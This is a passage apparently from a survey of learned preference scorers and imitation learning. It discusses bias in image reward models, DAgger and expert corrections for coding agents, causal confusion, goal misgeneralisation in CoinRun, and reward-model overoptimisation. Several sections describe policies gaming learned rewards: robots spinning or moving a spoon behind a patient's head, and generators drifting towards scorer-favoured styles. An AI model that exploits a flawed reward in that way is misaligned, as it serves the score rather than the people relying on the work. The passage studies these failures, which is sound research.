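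To test the scorers, the researchers took 100 photographs of celebrities and used an image-editing model to strengthen or weaken each of 40 features, such as "young", "chubby" or "attractive", which gave 16,000 images. They then measured the correlation between each scorer's output and the strength of the edits. "Attractive" had the highest correlation of any feature for HPSv2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64), HPSv3 (0.52) and MPS (0.49). ImageReward's correlation for "attractive" was only 0.30, and it disappeared when the scorer received a detailed caption of each image instead of "a photo of a face".

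Using an editing model to make a face more attractive can also change other things, such as how clean the image looks. The researchers therefore also tested HPSv3 on two sets of unedited photographs, and in both they found a correlation of 0.35 between attractiveness and score. Attractiveness would then account for about 12% of the variation in scores, a noticeable but minor share.

For CLIP and the LAION predictor, "attractive" wasn't among the five most strongly correlated features. Mannering and colleagues treat both as controls that weren't trained on human preferences, which is true of CLIP, but the LAION predictor learned from people's ratings. Based on the published figures, its correlation for "attractive" could also be as high as 0.31, about the same as ImageReward's. Learning from human judgements therefore doesn't always produce a strong attractiveness bias, and the kind of images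 and the question put to the raters may matter more.

ImageReward's result was relatively good, but its scores aren't neutral about faces. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) scored sets of similar images in which the people differed mainly in race and gender. ImageReward and HPS generally gave White people the highest scores, even for prompts with negative words such as "dishonest". Another scorer, VQAScore, ranked White people highest for positive prompts but lower for negative ones. VQAScore's pattern looks like a stereotype about who fits the words, whereas ImageReward and HPS seem to give White people a bonus whatever the words are.

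### Are the scorers doing their job?

One defense of these scorers is that they were built to predict what people like on average, and they do. Guo and colleagues accept that the models do what their developers claimed, but object to the goal itself. The attractive-face study partly supports the defense. If people rank attractive faces higher, a scorer that does the same has learned their taste correctly, even though it would be a poor judge of image quality.

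HPSv3 is good at its main task, predicting annotators' choices. On held-out pairs from its own dataset, it agreed with the annotators 76.9% of the time, compared with 65.6% for PickScore, 58.6% for ImageReward and 48.6% for a version of CLIP. But it was the worst scorer at picking unconventional images on request.

Whether 38.1% is a failure depends on whose taste HPSv3 should match. The labels in that test record which picture fits the prompt, not which one the average person would prefer after reading it. HPSv3's annotators were told not to judge by prompt fit alone, so they might have chosen the polished picture too. If so, HPSv3 would be generalising correctly to unusual prompts, and the low score would reflect a difference between what its annotators liked and what the user asked for. Showing the same pairs to those annotators would settle the question.

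The reply is much weaker when a developer uses the score to choose pictures for a particular person. A user who asks for a blurred, badly lit photograph has said how their taste differs from the average in the prompt, which the scorer can use. Serving such users doesn't have to make ordinary pictures worse. Guo and colleagues found that Google's image generator Nano Banana followed unconventional prompts well and still produced good conventional images, while some generators trained on aesthetic scores kept returning polished pictures.

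## Imitating human drivers, players and programmers outside the recorded data

The scorers discussed so far judge things made by others. An imitator also learns from recorded choices, but it then acts on what it learned, so its mistakes can take it outside the recorded data. These failures are easy to see, as when a kart falls off the track. Most of the experiments below date from before 2025 and used small networks, so their absolute scores are only of historical interest. They still show clearly how a model can predict recorded behaviour well but behave badly elsewhere.

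### Asking the expert about the imitator's mistakes

Ross and colleagues recorded a person steering a kart around one track in the racing game Super Tux Kart, then trained a simple linear model to predict the steering from a shrunken image of the screen. The track floats in space, and the game puts a kart that falls off back in the middle. Each lap gave about 1,000 examples, but training on more of the person's laps did not reduce the number of times the model's kart fell off. The laps were nearly all alike, and a driver who stays on the track rarely shows how to get back from its edge.

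DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, collects the missing examples in a loop:

1. The expert drives, and a first policy learns to copy the recordings.
2. The policy drives and gets the kart into situations of its own making.
3. The expert gives the right action for each of those situations.
4. The new examples join all the earlier ones, a new policy learns from the whole collection, and the loop returns to step 2.

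After 5 rounds the kart almost never fell off the track, and after 15 it never did. A kart trained with SMILe, an earlier method from Ross and Bagnell that randomly mixes the policies from different rounds, still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds. The kart trained and raced on the same track, so the experiment covers only the shift that a policy causes by its own driving and doesn't show how the policy would do on a different track.

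In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a distance. A policy cloned from it often ended up pressed against an obstacle and stayed there, because the recordings contained no examples of getting free. With DAgger, early policies also got stuck, but the expert then supplied the right action for those positions, and later policies were able to free themselves.

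The third test showed a much smaller improvement. The model read handwritten words one letter at a time, using its prediction for the previous letter to help predict the next. Ordinary training, which always supplied the correct previous letter, gave 83.6% accuracy, and DAgger gave 85.5%. Only 26 of the model's inputs depended on its previous prediction. The other 128 were the pixels of the current letter, which earlier mistakes did not affect.

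A scorer of finished work is a more extreme case, because none of its input depends on its previous scores. If it misjudges one essay in 100, it will misjudge about 10 in 1,000. Ross and Bagnell's theorem allows errors to grow with the square of the number of steps, but that cannot happen here. The theorem becomes relevant when a value function guides the writing of an essay sentence by sentence, because a poor early choice then changes every later draft that the function has to judge.

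### Coding agents that drift away from their teacher

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) still presents DAgger as one of three foundational methods for learning from demonstrations. A recent adaptation is for language models that fix software bugs, a task that can take up to 80 turns of reading files, editing them and running tests. At each turn the model's input is the whole history, including its own earlier reasoning, so an early misunderstanding stays in the input until the end.

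In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) began by measuring how far a student model's histories move away from those of its teacher, which they call the expert. The expert was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model, not a human programmer. The students were language models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, already trained on the expert's recorded work. The researchers used an embedding model to turn the history up to each turn into a list of 4,096 numbers, then calculated the distance between the student's and the expert's distributions of these lists.

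The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and then rose more slowly. Random subsets of the expert's own runs stayed very close to each other throughout, so the drift is more than ordinary variation between runs. It doesn't necessarily mean failure, because two competent programmers may look for the same bug in different places, and their histories would also differ more and more.

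DAgger would ask the expert for a single action at each point in the student's run. Nobody can test a single action, but software tests can check a complete repair, so Lauffer and colleagues let the expert finish the job. The student starts, and at a random turn between 0 and 30 the expert takes over. The expert isn't told that another model did the earlier work. If the finished repair passes the tests, the run becomes training data. The student is trained only on the expert's turns, with its own earlier turns as context. Lauffer and colleagues call such a run an on-policy expert correction. In one of them, the student failed to find the bug in 29 turns, and the expert then found and fixed it.

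The test set was SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 real software problems. The table shows results for the 32-billion-parameter student, which had already learned from 2,000 full expert runs.

| Further training | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2 |
| 3,000 full expert runs | 36.0 |
| 961 corrections and 961 full expert runs | 39.0 |
| 961 corrections and 2,000 full expert runs | 40.0 |
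| Corrections, also learning from the student's own turns | 31.8 |
| Corrections, without removing repetitive runs | 36.4 |

Replacing about a third of the full expert runs with corrections raised the score from 36.0% to 40.0%, or by 20 problems. Part of that gain could be luck. But when both training sets had about 2,000 runs, the student trained on the mixed set solved 23 more problems, and corrections also helped the 7-billion-parameter student more than full expert runs did.

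Lauffer and colleagues also compared corrections by the turn at which the expert took over. The score was 31.0% for takeovers in turns 0 to 6, 32.4% for turns 7 to 15, and 32.6% for turns 16 to 30. This fits the drift measurements, since an early takeover gives the expert little to correct, but the highest and lowest scores differ by only 8 problems.

The last row of the table matters for any model that learns from outcomes, because a repair can pass the tests even when the way of working was bad. Some passing runs repeated one action three times in a row or read files 20 or more times in a row. They made up 3.6% of the runs, and leaving them in lowered the score by 3.6 points. Training the larger student on its own successful runs also made it much worse.

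A writing model could also learn from corrections, but collecting them would take far more human work. The author it imitates would have to take over drafts the model had already damaged, and readers would have to decide which of the results to keep, because a story can't be checked with a pass-or-fail test.

### Robots with no expert on call

Robots raise the same problem. Gao, Gautam and colleagues point out in their survey *Physical AI* (October 2026) that a skill learned under one set of conditions may fail when the task, the environment or the robot's body changes, and they list generalisation among the open challenges. Failure is also more serious for robots, because failed attempts can damage things and an expert may not be available to correct them.

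Yoon and Seo (2026), in *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control*, try to manage without one. They add recordings of novices, mediocre experts and half-trained policies to a small set of expert demonstrations. The extra recordings visit many more situations, but plenty of the actions in them are bad. A second network, called a discriminator, therefore estimates the probability d that an action in a given situation came from the expert set, and the action counts in training with weight

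w = d / (1 − d).

An action with d = 0.8 gets a weight of 4, and one with d = 0.2 gets 0.25. In theory this weight equals the density ratio discussed earlier, which here is how much more common the action is in the expert's recordings than in the others. Yoon and Seo found that the discriminator became unstable with a few expert demonstrations and a million of the extra ones, which is the usual weakness of estimated ratios, so they added a term to its training to stabilize it.

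Once the robot is in use, the system monitors for distribution shift. When it detects a shift, it updates both networks on the robot's own recent experience, weighting the actions in the same way. In tests on simulated robots with noise added to their environment, the method beat the alternatives both before and after this update.

The discriminator is a learned scorer of how much an action looks like an expert's. During adaptation, it has to judge the robot's behaviour in the situations where it has the least data from experts. Added noise is also a fairly mild change, because the body and the task stay the same and the old demonstrations remain mostly relevant. A new arm could make an expert's recorded motion impossible, and it would then be a mistake to score actions highly for resembling that motion.

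### The brake light

A policy can also fail in situations that the recordings cover well, because it learned the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from images showing both the road and the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the network learns to brake when the light is on, even though the light is an effect of braking. A second network that can't see the dashboard has to use the road, and it drives well.

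The first network can score very well in tests. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, including 10 stops of 20 frames each, and the light follows the pedal by one frame. A network that brakes whenever the light is on makes one mistake at the start of each stop and one at the end, so it is right in 98% of frames. It would do equally well on new recordings of the same driver. On the road, the light comes on only after the network brakes, so the network never brakes.

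Training favours the light for the same reason that it can favour length over content. The light predicts the recorded actions better than the network can by detecting pedestrians, so more information makes the imitator worse. In the recordings, the light was controlled by a human driver who was responding to the road. Once the network is driving, its own previous action controls the light, which no longer reflects the road.

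De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in two control tasks and three Atari games by letting the policy see its previous action, which in the games appeared as a small number on the screen. Every policy predicted held-out demonstrations almost perfectly. The policies that could see their previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the policy that saw the number predicted the expert's actions better but played worse.

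They found the same pattern in results that Dequan Wang and others had published in 2019 for two driving policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One of the policies also received the car's recent positions as input.

| Policy | Prediction error on recordings (perplexity) | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the car's recent path | 0.834 | 144.9 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
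| Without it | 0.989 | 269.0 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The policy with the extra information predicted human driving better but drove only about half as far. The collision counts varied a lot, so they would be weak evidence on their own. Drivers usually keep doing what they were doing a moment ago, so their recent path predicts their next action very well but is a poor guide to when they should change course.

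As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues train one network that can act with any subset of its inputs switched off, then experiment to find the right subset. With 30 inputs there are over a billion subsets, so they estimate how much each input helps instead of trying every combination. In one version they run the policies that different subsets produce and compare the rewards. In the other they ask an expert about the situations where the policies disagree most. Both versions helped in the two control tasks, but only the first helped in the Atari games. Taste rarely comes with a reward like a game score, so a model of taste would usually have to rely on the second version.

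The method also needs inputs that separate the real causes from the misleading ones. When de Haan and colleagues scrambled the inputs of one task so that each was a mixture of all the original ones, the average reward with expert questions fell from −140 to −165. Text is scrambled in a similar way, since no single input to a reward model represents only length.

Hiding the light would not be enough if the camera never showed the hazard, as with the slippery road in the earlier driving example. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats the hazard as a hidden variable that causes both the braking and the light.

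A model that scores taste can also learn to rely on an effect of what it should predict, as with the brake light. Suppose a scorer trains on votes for comments on a website, where authors of popular comments often add a line thanking readers for the votes. That line results from approval, so it would identify the preferred comment very reliably, both in the training data and in a held-out test. A new draft that nobody has voted on has no such line, so the scorer would have to judge it without its best cue. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) reports that causal confusion also occurs in rewards learned from preferences between robot behaviours, even with large numbers of comparisons.

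### Predicting players of a different strength

In chess, the person being imitated can change as well as the situation. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) trained nine networks, all called Maia, to predict the move a person would make rather than the best move. Each network learned from 12 million online games between players in the same 100-point rating band. The bands ran from 1100, for fairly weak players, to 1900, for strong amateurs. They then tested every network on every band.

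| Model | Band it predicted best | Accuracy there (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 1200 | 50.8 |
| Maia 1300 | 1400 | 51.8 |
| Maia 1500 | 1700 | 52.2 |
| Maia 1700 | 1800 | 52.7 |
| Maia 1900 | 1900 | 52.9 |

Accuracy fell smoothly as the players' ratings moved away from each model's best band. The lowest accuracy was 46%, for Maia 1900 predicting players rated 1100, which is at most about 5 points below what Maia 1100 achieved on them. Many chess moves are obvious at any level, such as recapturing a piece, and this keeps the gap small. Maia 1100 and Maia 1900 predicted the same move in 65% of positions, so nearly all of the gap must come from the other 35%, where the better-matched model would lead by up to about 14 points.

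The drop combines item shift and preference shift. Weaker players reach different positions than stronger players do, and they also choose differently in the same position. The game records include positions that hundreds of people have faced, so testing only on those could isolate the preference shift.

Ordinary chess programs did not predict human moves as well as Maia. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg weakened Stockfish, a leading program, by limiting how many moves ahead it could look. Every version matched the moves of strong players more often than those of weak players, and none matched more than about 41%. The weakened program lost more often, but it did not make the mistakes that weak players make. A value function that predicts the winner very well may therefore be a poor model of how people judge a position.

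Giving Maia the last six moves by each player raised its accuracy by about 3 points, whereas giving the driving policy the car's recent path made it drive worse. These results don't conflict, because Maia's accuracy was measured on positions that people reached in their own games. The comparable measure in the driving table is prediction error, which also improved with history. Maia's gain in accuracy doesn't show whether it would play more like a person over a whole game, in positions that its own moves had led to.

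When a beginner and an expert would move differently in the same position, a single model cannot predict both without information about the players. Scorers in RMGAP needed the user's request for the same reason. *Maia-2* (2024) replaces the separate networks with one that receives the ratings of both the player to move and the opponent. It predicted moves better than Maia 1100 and Maia 1900 at almost every combination of ratings. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older models, which had trained only on games between players of similar strength and have a different architecture. Still, they lost substantial accuracy outside their own rating bands, while Maia-2 could adjust to the players' ratings.

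### Thirty million positions from too few games

DeepMind first trained AlphaGo, the program that beat a leading Go professional in 2016, on human games. One of its networks learned to predict expert moves from about 30 million positions and was right 57% of the time on positions it hadn't seen. DeepMind also needed a value network to predict the winner from a given position.

In the first attempt, the network was trained on the human games and largely memorised them. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions but 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and have the same winner, so the network could learn to recognise a game and recall its result. The 30 million positions came from only about 160,000 games, each with one result.

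DeepMind then had the program play 30 million games against itself and took one position from each, according to the online explainer *AlphaGo*. The error was now 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones, so almost no gap remained.

Both the players and the number of separate games changed, and the explanation based on repeated results points to the number of games, so the comparison doesn't show that human games are bad training data. The new test positions also came from self-play, so a small gap there doesn't prove that the network could judge human games. DeepMind tested that separately on positions from expert games. The network's predictions were nearly as accurate as those from playing each position out many times with a strong policy, and they took about 15,000 times less computation.

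Preference data can have the same hidden shortage when many answers share a few prompts, and the error bound from Lee and colleagues reflects a similar limit. DeepMind's solution is mostly unavailable for taste, because people would have to read and judge 30 million poems written by a model, whereas a program can use the rules of Go to determine who won each of 30 million games.

### When the value function and the behaviour disagree

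*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) compares agents' value functions with their behavior in new environments. The agents learned from rewards, not from human demonstrations, but the experiment is relevant to any system that trains a policy and a value function together.

In the video game CoinRun, an agent runs from left to right past enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward only when it reaches a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles competently. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent kept its skills but used them for the wrong goal.

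They then examined the value function, using 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. Its estimates were much higher near the end of a level than anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference. The value function had apparently learned to assign high value to being next to the end wall.

To test whether the agent had learned the same thing, researchers let it pass through the wall. Its value estimate peaked just before the wall, so an agent that followed its value function would have stopped there or come back. This agent kept going right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall.

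In this kind of training, the value function helps to calculate whether an action turned out better than expected, but only the policy chooses actions during play. Running right, reaching the wall and getting the coin all brought the same reward in the training levels, so the value function and the policy could learn different goals. Langosco and colleagues point out that the behaviour could go wrong even if the value function had learned the correct goal. By the same reasoning, a policy trained with a reward model may behave badly in unfamiliar situations even if the reward model passes every test on unfamiliar items.

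Some ambiguities can't be resolved from the training data. In a maze experiment, the reward in training was always a yellow diagonal line. The test mazes contained a red line and a yellow gem, and the agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 cases. This was a mistake if the designer cared about shape but not if they cared about colour, and the training mazes were equally consistent with both.

More varied training helped, although the amount needed differed between tasks. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failures. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the original experiment and found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find it anywhere. But in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese near the upper right corner, agents kept relying on its usual location until the researchers varied its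 position over a fairly large region.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls a level "distinguishing" if pursuing the wrong goal leads to different behaviour from pursuing the right one. In preference data, a pair is distinguishing for length if people preferred the shorter answer. Such pairs are far more common than the distinguishing levels that helped so much in CoinRun, which made up 2% of the total, yet reward models still learn to favour length.

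The likely reason is that human choices are noisy, unlike the reward for reaching a coin. One level with a misplaced coin is enough to contradict the rule that running right earns the reward, but a Bradley-Terry model can learn that longer answers are better and treat choices of the shorter answer as noise.

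## What happens when outputs are optimised for the score

A model that imitates recorded behaviour drifts away from the recorded data through its own mistakes. Optimising outputs for a learned score also moves them away from the scorer's training data, but towards whatever the scorer rates highly. An item can get a high score because it is good or because the scorer overrates it, and strong selection favours both.

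Suppose a model writes short stories in three styles, and both the readers and the scorer use a scale from 0 to 10.

| Style | Share of stories | Readers' rating | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 89% | 5 | 5 |
| Vivid | 10% | 8 | 8 |
| Florid | 1% | 2 | 9 |

The scorer is wrong only about florid stories. When two stories differ in style, it ranks them correctly 90% of the time. Suppose the model writes N stories for each request and only the one with the highest score is kept.

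| Candidates (N) | Florid winners | Average score | Average readers' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 4% | 6.2 | 5.9 |
| 16 | 15% | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| 64 | 47% | 8.5 | 5.2 |
| 256 | 92% | 8.9 | 2.5 |

As the number of candidates grows, the average score keeps rising, but the readers' rating rises at first and then falls far below its starting point. Only the style of the stories that reach the readers has changed; the scorer and the readers' taste are the same. With 64 or more candidates, almost every pair of selected stories that differ in style has one florid story and one vivid one. The scorer ranks all of these pairs wrongly, so its accuracy on the selected stories is close to zero.

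### A reward learned once and never updated

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots by asking people to compare one- to two-second clips of the agents' behaviour. They trained a reward model on people's choices and used its output as the agents' reward. They kept updating the reward model with comparisons of new clips as the agents' behaviour changed.

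To test whether these updates mattered, Christiano and colleagues also collected all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't score any, so the same volley repeated endlessly. The reward model, trained only on early clips, had learned only part of what counts as good play. The labels in this test came from the game's real score, so human error can't explain the result. They concluded that people generally need to give feedback throughout training.

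### Curves of learned and true reward

Measuring this effect precisely would take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices between answers. They then optimised a chatbot's answers for a small model's score and checked the results with the large model, whose score they call the gold reward.

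They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which grows as the distribution of optimised outputs moves away from the original policy's. For best-of-N selection it follows directly from the number of candidates:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

This gives 1.4 for 10 candidates, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the average gold reward, measured from its starting level, closely followed

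- d(α − βd) for best-of-N selection
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

α and β have different values for each method. In both formulas, α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly further optimisation reduces it. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold reward is α²/(4β). If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the peak comes at d = 2, or about 150 candidates, and the gain is 1. Halving β would double the maximum gain, but reaching it would take about 24 million candidates. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

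Gao and colleagues expect that the gold reward falls mainly because optimisation pushes outputs outside the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout the training data but not at the lengths that optimisation produces. If they are right, β largely measures the damage from this shift. β decreased smoothly as the reward models got larger. Ordinary noise in the scores is not enough to explain the fall. If a learned score is the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, selecting for high scores partly selects for noise, so the gold reward rises only half as fast as the score but never falls.

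The curves are smooth only when averaged over many questions. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the small reward model picked "A sponge" from 10 candidates, which had a gold reward of 0.48. From 100, it picked a description of a tornado, which it scored much higher but which had a gold reward of −0.34. From 30,000, it picked an answer about a pothole, and the gold reward rose to 0.55. The large model, which gives the gold reward, is an imperfect substitute for people, because it rated the pothole above the sponge, the usual answer to the riddle.

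More preference data helped beyond about 2,000 comparisons, but training on the same comparisons four times did not help. A larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Penalising the policy for drifting from its starting point had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training early. It did not raise the gold reward at any given distance from that starting point, although Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their training settings.

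Their formula also estimates how much updating the reward model helps. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, dividing the training into k rounds, each with a fresh reward model, adds βd log k to the final gold reward. Going from one round to two then helps as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in later work by Wolf and colleagues, where repeated retraining slowed the damage but each round helped less than the one before.

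### Later tests of the curves

The reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments as the gold reward and found that the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Smaller policies, and policies held closer to their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting the training objective for length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

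According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Khalaf and colleagues have shown that a rise followed by a fall is inevitable for best-of-N and a broad class of related methods. This can't hold for a reward model that ranks every answer correctly, because *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that such a model is always optimal for best-of-N.

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

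√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. In their mathematical model, every answer has an independent, normally distributed reward. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of 2M such answers is only about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above average. The comparisons reveal nothing about any other answer, so further optimisation can't find anything better except by luck.

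The formula suggests increasing K in step with log M. For best-of-N, K is about log N − 1, so a developer with ten times as many comparisons could use about ten times as many candidates. The benefit would be modest, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by only 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, learned scorers with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 8,192 candidate answers. For the smallest scorer, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold reward, log M explained 99.0%, and √M explained 80.3%. This test barely distinguishes √log M from log M, but √log M did significantly better for the larger scorers when the labels had no noise.

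Each prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so the larger datasets also had more prompts. Some of the benefit may come from the variety of prompts, which Lee and colleagues' error bound treats separately from the number of answers. The experiments used no human labels and didn't train a policy. The fitted formula describes the height of the peak but not how far quality falls afterwards.

### Accurate reward models that train bad robots

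Control tasks let researchers check a learned reward against an exact true one. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) used simulated robots that reach for a target, feed a patient or scratch a patient's itch. They used the true reward function to label about 52,000 pairs of behaviours for each task. They trained one policy on the reward learned from those pairs and another on the true reward. In the last three columns, the figure for the policy trained on the learned reward comes first.

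| Task | Test accuracy (%) | Learned reward | True reward | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6 | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10 / 83 |
| Feeding | 97.6 | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60 / 99 |
| Scratching | 92.8 | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1 / 97 |

In every task, the worse policy received the higher learned reward. The training algorithm had therefore optimised the reward as intended, and the fault was in the reward.

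The reaching robot folded its arm and spun very fast. Speed was slightly correlated with true reward in the training data, so the reward model gave it a small bonus. A bonus of 0.1 per unit of speed, for example, adds at most 0.2 points when speeds range from 0 to 2, but adds 5 points at a speed of 50. The feeding robot moved the spoon past the patient's mouth and behind the head. In most recordings the spoon approached from the front, so the reward model learned to always give more reward for moving it further in that direction.

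Tien and colleagues then varied which features the reward model could use. In the reaching task, speeds and joint angles play no part in the true reward. Removing these distractor features greatly improved the policy, and the policy did worse the more of them were left in. Removing distractors didn't help in the feeding task, because the misleading cue there was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the reward model needs.

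They also added four kinds of noise to the labels, one at a time. The simulated judge made random errors more often when two behaviours were close in quality, gave more weight to the end of each recording, skipped pairs in which both behaviours were poor, or chose the wrong behaviour 10% of the time. Test accuracy stayed high, but the policies got much worse. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse policies than models with 98.5% accuracy that were trained on less data.

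The distance between the learned and true rewards in the feeding task helps explain this. A distance of zero means that the two are equivalent. On the kind of behaviour in the training data, a reward model trained on noisy labels was closer to the true reward than one trained on clean labels (0.136 against 0.165). On behaviour that arose during policy training, it was further away (0.164 against 0.130). A larger reward model was likewise closer than a smaller one on the first kind of behaviour and further away on the second.

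Hiding relevant information from the reward model lowered the success rate most in the feeding task. In a separate set of runs, the robot succeeded 97% of the time when trained with a reward model that could detect what happened to the food. When the reward model lacked that information, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food, and the success rate fell to 4%. A policy trained on the true reward reached 99% without detecting the food, so the missing information was necessary for learning the reward but not for doing the task. A taste scorer can face the same problem when people judge something it can't access, such as whether a recipe tastes good.

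The exception was a simulated running robot, for which the reward model was roughly correct once it had about 7,000 preference pairs. With the largest dataset, the policy trained on the learned reward still performed poorly, but the learned reward correctly gave a higher score to the policy trained on the true reward, so the failure came from policy training. The true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which makes it simpler than most human judgements of quality, and Tien and colleagues attribute the reward model's success to that simplicity.

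### Image generators that keep returning polished pictures

Image generators provide a test closer to human taste. DanceFlux is a version of the image generator Flux Dev, further trained to raise two scores, HPSv2.1 for general appeal and CLIP for matching the prompt. Guo and colleagues asked both models for pictures with an unconventional look, using the 300 pairs of prompts from their audit of scorers. About 64% of the time, DanceFlux's picture for the unconventional prompt matched that prompt no better than its ordinary picture did.

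Asking for an unconventional look in the prompt lowered the HPSv3 score by 3.2 points for Flux Dev but only 1.1 for DanceFlux. Since HPSv3 strongly favours polished images, this suggests that DanceFlux's pictures stayed more polished.

Guo and colleagues then wrote 30 neutral prompts and added an emotion to each. BLIP, the image-text model from the audit, measured how well the resulting faces showed the emotion, with higher numbers meaning a better match.

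| Generator | Angry | Fearful | Sad | Happy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| DanceFlux | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| Flux Krea | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

DanceFlux got better at happy faces, so a general loss of skill can't explain its worse results on the other three. Including CLIP in the reward didn't prevent these declines, even though CLIP recognised unconventional pictures well in the audit.

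Training on preferences doesn't always have this effect. Flux Krea, whose developers trained it to match their own taste instead of a general standard, followed unconventional prompts better than any other Flux model in the test. It also started from a rawer version of the generator, which may be the main reason. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore made its pictures more polished but didn't significantly reduce how often it followed unconventional prompts. In the audit, PickScore had recognised unconventional pictures much more reliably than HPSv2.1. A scorer that can recognise when a picture matches an unconventional prompt may therefore do less harm as a reward, but two generators are not enough to establish this.

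### Research ideas that improved

Training against a learned judge can also succeed in a field where nobody can quickly check the answer. Tong and colleagues trained Scientific Thinker, a language model that reads a paper's title and abstract and proposes a follow-up idea. It writes several ideas for each paper. A small version of Scientific Judge, the team's model for predicting citations, then compares every pair of ideas, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins.

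Three other language models voted on whether an idea from the trained 30-billion-parameter model or one from its starting version had more potential impact. The trained model won 81.5% of the time on 200 papers, and 83.0% on 200 papers published after those used in training. Training also raised the model's average win rate against three leading language models from 30% to 54%.

But most of this improvement did not depend on teaching the judge scientific taste. When Tong and colleagues used an untrained language model as the judge, the resulting policy still beat the starting version in 73.0% of comparisons on the original papers and 70.5% on the later ones. Since an even match would be 50%, the untrained judge produced about 73% of the improvement on the original papers and 62% on the later ones. Training the judge on citations added about 17 wins out of 200 on the original papers and 25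 on the later ones.

The rest of the improvement could come from better ideas or from a style that language models generally rate highly. All the voters were language models, so they may share the reward model's errors. This is a serious possibility because Ji and colleagues found that such judges were poor at recognising which version of an idea had more substance. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test the ideas experimentally. A cheaper first check would be to ask researchers to compare ideas from the two trained policies without telling them which policy produced each idea.

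### What accuracy on fixed pairs predicts

Accuracy helps rule out very weak reward models. *RewardBench 2* (2025) trained chatbots with a range of reward models and found that its benchmark scores roughly predicted chatbot quality at the low end. But reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good chatbots.

The match between the reward model and the policy mattered more. Policies did significantly worse when the reward model was built from a different starting model or had trained on different kinds of prompts. A developer could therefore get worse results with the top reward model on a leaderboard than with a lower-ranked one built from the same starting model as the policy.

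In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on pairs of Reddit stories with different numbers of votes, then trained smaller judges to match its choices. Some of the smaller judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and others gave only a verdict. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often at every size.

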